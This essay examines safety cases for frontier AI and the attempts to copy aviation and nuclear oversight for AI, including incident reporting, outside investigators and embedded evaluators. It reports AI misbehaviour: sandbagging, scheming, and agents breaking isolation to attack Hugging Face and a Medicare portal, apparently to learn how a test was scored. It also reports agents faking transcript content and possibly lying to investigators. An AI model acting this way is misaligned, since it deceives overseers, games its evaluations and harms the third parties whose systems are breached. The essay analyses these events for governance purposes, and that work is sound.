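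*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) looked at how companies and governments could use safety cases. It identified three obstacles: the methods were at an early stage, nobody knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and neither developers nor regulators had the capacity to review the cases properly.

The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers and outside collaborators have since written safety case sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to safety cases in their frameworks for dangerous capabilities.

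### Arguing that a model cannot do something

One of these templates, from November 2024, sets out how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. In an invented example that follows its outline, a developer argues in four steps that its model cannot help an unskilled criminal break into a company's network.

1. The developer describes the attack. The criminal has to find a weakness, get in and spread through the network.
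2. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the attack, in this case 40 practice networks that are easier to break into than real ones.
3. It gives the model a fair chance, with ordinary hacking tools and five attempts at each network.
4. The model fails all 200 attempts, so the developer infers that it would also fail against a real company.

A single success against a real network would disprove the claim, but the failures are much weaker evidence for it. By the 3/n rule from aviation, 200 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt. At that rate, a criminal who made 200 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer stopped the criminal first.

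The tests may also understate the risk. A criminal may only need help writing a convincing email, which the practice networks do not test. Someone who can do two parts of the attack may need the model only for the third. After release, someone may write better software around the model, so a test that was fair in March may not show what the model can do by June. The developer could respond by testing people and the model together, letting outside hackers choose the tools, and repeating the tests after release.

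A reader who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, with independent doubts about each, should be about 66% sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Such calculations are a rough guide at best. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found in 2017 that the methods engineers had proposed for calculating confidence in a safety case could give implausible results.

Sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability, has no counterpart in older engineering. Anthropic's sketches of safety cases concern a hypothetical model whose developer cannot rule out that it would sandbag or undermine monitoring. To check for sandbagging, developers can train the model on correct solutions and test it again, since a model that was holding back should improve suddenly. The result would be inconclusive if the model could also resist the training.

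Developers can no longer make this argument about hacking for models such as GPT-6 Astra, so a case for releasing one has to rest on safeguards and the model's behavior.

### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins and colleagues work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed Goal Structuring Notation in the 1990s. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. People usually justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. That justification fails if AI developers do not also adopt those industries' techniques.

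Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. The argument is in effect that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An engineering case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Engineers test aircraft engines by firing birds into them, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. A similar case for AI would cover what the developer removed from the training data, what the training rewarded, and whether managers considered the dangers of a new design before anyone built it.

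Such a safety case would also rest on hazard analysis. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides what counts. A model that flatters its users may cause psychological harm well below that level, and a safety case limited to catastrophes will not cover it.

They also find faults in the arguments. The template on hacking claims that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and supports this directly with test results, without explaining why those results support the claim. In the invented example, the missing explanation is the reason for thinking that practice networks resemble real ones, and several of the doubts arose over that point. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case" that argues the opposite side. According to Feakins and colleagues,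 risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a fair point about the history, but it is not a reason to avoid asking someone to argue the other side.

The top claim in their alternative example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two dangerous events. In one, the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

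A model can give information about weapons because its training text discusses them, and the developer cannot remove all of that text. So the developer trains the model on people's ratings of its replies. Because this is imperfect, the developer also trains it to reason about a safety policy before replying. Some risk remains, and training on ratings adds a new one, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that match their views. A named person then has to accept the remaining risks or pay for more work.

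For deceptive alignment, Feakins and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which extra training reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest treating the remaining scheming as residual risk. But even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 instances in a million tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Their example also combines evidence from studies of different models, so it can serve as a template for a safety case but could not justify releasing any one system.

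They also observe that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle, under which an operator may refuse a precaution only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, eases the problem. ALARP does little to help, because no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the principle would prohibit every release until someone set a limit on the probability.

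AI researchers have reasons for working differently. Nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will alter a model's aims, whereas engineers can calculate how much stronger a thicker beam will be. Evidence about the design is therefore less useful for a model than for an aircraft, and a developer depends more on testing the finished model. But if a model may behave differently when tested, the tests are less useful too, and records of what the training rewarded matter more. The possibility of sandbagging is a good reason to accept much of the York critique.

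### Greenblatt's objection

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that companies should publish risk reports instead. A developer that has to conclude that its system is safe has a reason to choose evidence that supports that conclusion, while a risk report can conclude that the danger is considerable. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also collects evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has rediscovered the old worry about paper safety.

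The two sides want much the same evidence, but the conclusion a document is meant to reach still matters. A regulator can refuse an unconvincing safety case and keep the plant closed. When a company approves its own case, nobody has that power, so an honest estimate of the risk may be more useful to outsiders. Anthropic's Risk Reports are close to what Greenblatt proposed.

### A safety case for training

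In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which moves the focus to an earlier stage. It proposes that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The aim is full safety cases, but OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

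The documents would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the measures, such as preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company.

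The review process is the most detailed part, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk independently in a written dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

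The dissent directly addresses Leveson's criticism and is close to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues wanted. The proposal also answers part of the York critique by bringing the safety case into development. But it lacks the outside regulator of the British system, and everyone who can veto a training run works for the company conducting it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when something prevented it.

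The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, and that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. By 18 November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since suggested that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce this.

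The best-known public examples are still partial. The institute's templates have blanks for a developer to fill in, and Anthropic's sketches describe a hypothetical model. None of the AI safety-case papers that Feakins and colleagues surveyed had gone through formal peer review. The closest thing to an independently reviewed case for a real model may be a report that Anthropic published in October 2025. It covered only the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic argued was very low. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed.

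Outsiders began to see some of OpenAI's material in November 2026. The company signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Transluce, is to receive "safety case documentation" while it examines OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research has the broader task of assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promises public reports after four months' work by a team of six. Together, the four claims resemble the middle of a safety case, with an outsider checking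 the evidence for each, but they leave out misuse by people and what happens after a model's release.

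## Reporting, investigating and inspecting: aviation and nuclear institutions as models for AI, 2020 to 2026

Airlines and nuclear operators have much less choice than AI companies about letting outsiders see the evidence behind a safety case. Pilots report their own mistakes, independent investigators take over after a crash, and government inspectors have offices at reactors. Since 2020 people have tried to build AI versions of all three institutions, and the events of 2026 were their first serious test.

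### What the originals rely on

Aviation's confidential reporting system works because the FAA usually waives the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own violations. The NTSB, which investigates American crashes, relies on legal powers to take charge of wreckage and compel people to hand over records or testify. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB runs the investigation and writes the report.

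Resident inspection is less familiar. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, began stationing inspectors permanently at reactors in the late 1970s and usually has two or more at each site. Under its rules, operators must give inspectors an office and the same "immediate unfettered access" as a regular employee. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors watch the control room, read the fault records and compare what they see with the plant's licence. They may not own shares in the operator, and the NRC normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Operators pay for inspection through mandatory fees.

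Even so, inspectors miss things. Some were based at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate almost all the way through its reactor's steel lid over several years. Workers found the hole in 2002.

Nuclear operators also inspect one another. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant and grades it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other", because another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants.

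INPO's peer pressure worked better when a regulator backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that top management was at fault, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

### What counts as an AI incident

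The AI Incident Database, which went online in 2020, was modeled on aviation's records of past accidents. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted developers to look up earlier failures so they could avoid repeating them. Volunteers and editors compile it mostly from news reports, so a failure usually enters the database only after a journalist learns of it. This differs greatly from aviation, where pilots can tell NASA about mistakes that nobody else noticed.

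Lawmakers have since added duties to report, each with its own definition.

| Scheme | What counts as an incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | Death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft; listed near-accidents, such as a flight-control failure | Immediately |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | None, since reports are voluntary |
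| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

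New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 differ because an auditor can examine a developer's safeguards before anything has gone wrong.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. Most people would call this an incident, but whether it had to be reported depends on how the rules are worded. Nobody was hurt, and California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That leaves California's clause on deception, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a category that fits better, serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting. However, the AI Act's duties concern models on the market,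 and about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Counts of incidents are hard to compare for the same reason. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic has reported four incidents, but it counted only cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, so these figures don't show which company has the worse record.

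### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. The same week, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skill. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

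| | Aviation inquiry | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A government agency chooses the investigators | OpenAI invited them; they took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Questions | The agency decides, and may examine design, training and the regulator | Seven, agreed with OpenAI in advance |
| Access | Wreckage, flight recorders, records and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages and conversations with nine researchers; no use of the main model |
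| Powers | Can compel evidence | Could only ask |
| Publication | The agency decides what to publish, after the parties comment | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms |

The agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned. They left out how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. An inquiry into the 737 MAX with the same limits could have explained how the software pushed the nose down, but not why Boeing let it rely on one sensor or why the FAA approved it.

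METR had wanted a broader investigation. It published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, according to its list of posts, a day before it settled the scope with OpenAI. As The Decoder summarises the proposal, investigators should be able to run every model involved, recreate similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. They might also remove parts of that data and retrain a model to find out which parts caused the behaviour. At OpenAI, METR's investigators could not run the main model, though the company told them that its own researchers could not either.

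The investigators depended on OpenAI for access and data. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. For most of their time on site, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The company twice invited them back, the second time adding nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. They praise OpenAI's openness and call the exercise an excellent precedent, but an aviation investigator would not need an invitation to return.

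Two other problems have no counterpart in aviation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators' agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands or results that the attacking agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones.

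### Telling the people affected

American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or a listed serious incident, even if they cannot yet explain it. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens must also quickly alert the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company delayed telling the Australian government. Until it was told, the government could not look for damage unless it had noticed the intrusion itself. The reporting laws would not necessarily have helped, because under California's law reports go to a Californian emergency office, and under the EU's they go to European regulators. Neither law has a procedure like aviation's for alerting another country.

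A company also has to find an incident before it can report it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its models got into outside systems during tests that an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found some that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth case from January. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but one organisation must have gone about seven months without a warning from the company. The discovery is modest evidence for the value of outside investigation, since preparing material for METR exposed the gap before METR had read any of it.

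### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. As described, this access would be close to what NRC rules guarantee a resident inspector.

Anthropic's earlier terms had been much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither.

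The new arrangement, announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined types of redaction, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish.

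Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and six people cannot audit a frontier lab. A more basic difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

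Money can compromise independence too. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts donations and refuses payment from the companies, but it uses computing credits they provide.

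OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, consists of four short pilots. Two are the work by Apollo Research and Transluce on OpenAI's safety claims and tests. In the other two, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a company called Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

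The assessors have much less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

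Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects mainly that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots and their choice of partners, but notes that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking that kind of compliance is the main job of a resident inspector. The pilots are closer to commissioned research, and may still produce valuable findings about the models.

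### Protection for the people who talk

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

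Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but the fear is a problem either way. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA instead of their regulator, but no AI body offers employees a similar channel with legal backing. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one what to look for may have no protection.

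### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, single-page document, has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for hacking that nobody intended.
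2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. An auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. Weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed, just as a reliable machine can be unsafe.

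Little of this was due by early December. On 3 December the signatories met the government's AI task force and agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. OpenAI says its four pilots help it meet the accord.

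Even a voluntary promise can acquire legal weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If outside audits become common, a court might similarly decide that any reasonable developer would have had one. State attorneys general also have some legal power over AI companies already. They obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it changed its corporate structure, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover the decisions that led to the breach, such as how to supervise an unreleased model. But lawsuits come after the damage, and neither courts nor attorneys general have inspectors inside AI companies.

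### The case against copying

Kierans and colleagues describe a dispute over how far such analogies hold. Some people think controls from older industries need only small adjustments for AI. Others, including Kierans and colleagues, would match each tool to the kind of harm it handles best. There are good reasons to be cautious about all three institutions.

Peer review may be the hardest to transfer. American utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another their problems. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a reviewer would need to see much of the information that rivals most want. As with nuclear operators, one AI company's failure can harm the others, as when the breach damaged trust in other developers. But customers can switch from one chatbot to another, and a company may expect to gain from a competitor's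 accident.

The amount of material to review is another difficulty. Investigators can study a plane crash for a year because crashes are rare. After missing its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Any inspector of an AI company would also have to rely heavily on AI, with the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found. Inspectors also need a standard to inspect against. A resident inspector checks a reactor against its licence, but American AI developers have no licence and can rewrite their own safety frameworks.

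The companies' main objection is that openness can cause harm. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. METR's analysis was separate from the embedded programme and drew on about 11 weeks of internal data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up AI development, which would increase the danger.

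This is a good reason to keep some findings secret, but a weaker reason to let the company choose which ones. Aircraft manufacturers also have trade secrets, and the NTSB sees them during its investigations. American law generally protects that information, but lets the agency publish it when public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment.
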